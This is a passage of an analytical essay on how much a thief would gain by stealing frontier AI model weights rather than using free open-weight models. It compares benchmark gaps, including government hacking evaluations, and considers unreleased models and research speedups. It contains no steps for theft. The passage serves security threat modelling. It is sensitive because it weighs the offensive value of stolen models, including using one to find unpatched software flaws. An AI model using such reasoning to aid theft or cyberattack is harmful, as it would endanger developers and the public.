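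A small gap between models' average scores can hide a large gap in hacking ability. In July 2026, K3 was three points behind the leading model on the Intelligence Index. But when UK AISI and CAISI gave it 41 known flaws in the software that runs web-page code in Chrome, it never took full control of the target, while the best closed models did so for 20 of the flaws on average. In The Last Ones, a 32-step hacking test, K3 reached step 17 on average and the best US models reached step 28.5.

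### What a thief gains over a free download

Anyone can download a strong model legally, so the benefit of a theft is

gain = V(stolen model, H) − V(best free model, H)

where H is the hardware the thief can afford and V is the value of what a model can do on it. The thief pays for H in both cases, so the running cost largely cancels out. By Li's central estimate, for example, Claude Fable 5 would just fit on the same B300 node as K3.

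Ord's point still holds in a weaker form, because a small H can reduce the gain. A thief with few chips can't use the very large token budgets at which newer models keep improving, and may therefore miss much of what makes the stolen model better.

In early December 2026, the best open-weight model was about three months behind the leading model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) bases this estimate on an Artificial Analysis index that compares models over time. Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 337, a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier.

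Other measurements mostly give longer gaps. They come from CAISI, two more Epoch AI publications (*Open-weight models* and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*) and *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) by Mozilla, which campaigns for open models.

| Ability | Date | Open-weight model | Months behind | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 | Raschka |
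| General | December 2026 | Amazon Ergo, the best US model | 6 | Raschka |
| General | January–May 2026 | Best at each time | 4 on average | Epoch AI |
| General | April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 | CAISI |
| Length of task | September 2026 | Best available | 4.4 | Mozilla |
| Reasoning about furniture assembly | September 2026 | Best available | 7 | Epoch AI |
| Hacking | Mid-2026 | GLM-5.2 | 4–7 | UK AISI |
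| Hacking | October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 | Barry |

These figures show how long ago closed models reached the level of today's open ones. A thief would want to know how long open models will take to match today's closed ones, which could be longer or shorter. Getting the stolen model to run also uses up some of that time, whereas the free open models come with working software.

The lead would grow if open-weight developers slowed down. The US export rule of November 2026 may slow them by delaying Moonshot's releases. The rule could make US weights more attractive to steal by making Chinese models weaker.

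### When the stolen model is unreleased

Anyone can pay to use a released closed model, subject to its safeguards and the developer's monitoring. Outsiders can't buy access to an unreleased model, so stealing the weights may be the only way for them to get its abilities.

Stealing an unreleased model also gives the thief a longer lead over open models. If a developer has kept a model private for three months and open models are three months behind the developer's public ones, the thief could be about six months ahead. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the scores in his comparison earlier with private models. Competitors also can't train their own models on the answers of a model they can't use, which may slow their efforts to catch up.

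Claude Mythos Preview is a partial example. In April 2026, Anthropic gave access only to selected defenders, who used it to find over 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Fasano and colleagues describe it as the first model able to build sophisticated attacks from start to finish on its own. Within about five months, they judged that GLM-5.3 was also strong at this. Someone who had stolen Mythos Preview at the start could have searched for the same flaws while most were still unfixed.

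Banerjee sees the most value in an unreleased model that speeds up AI research. In his example, a company's internal model makes research five times as fast, and a country that steals it gets the same benefit. The thief's hardware also matters most here, because AI research needs chips for experiments as well as for running the model. A country with far fewer chips than the developer would probably get much less than a fivefold speedup.
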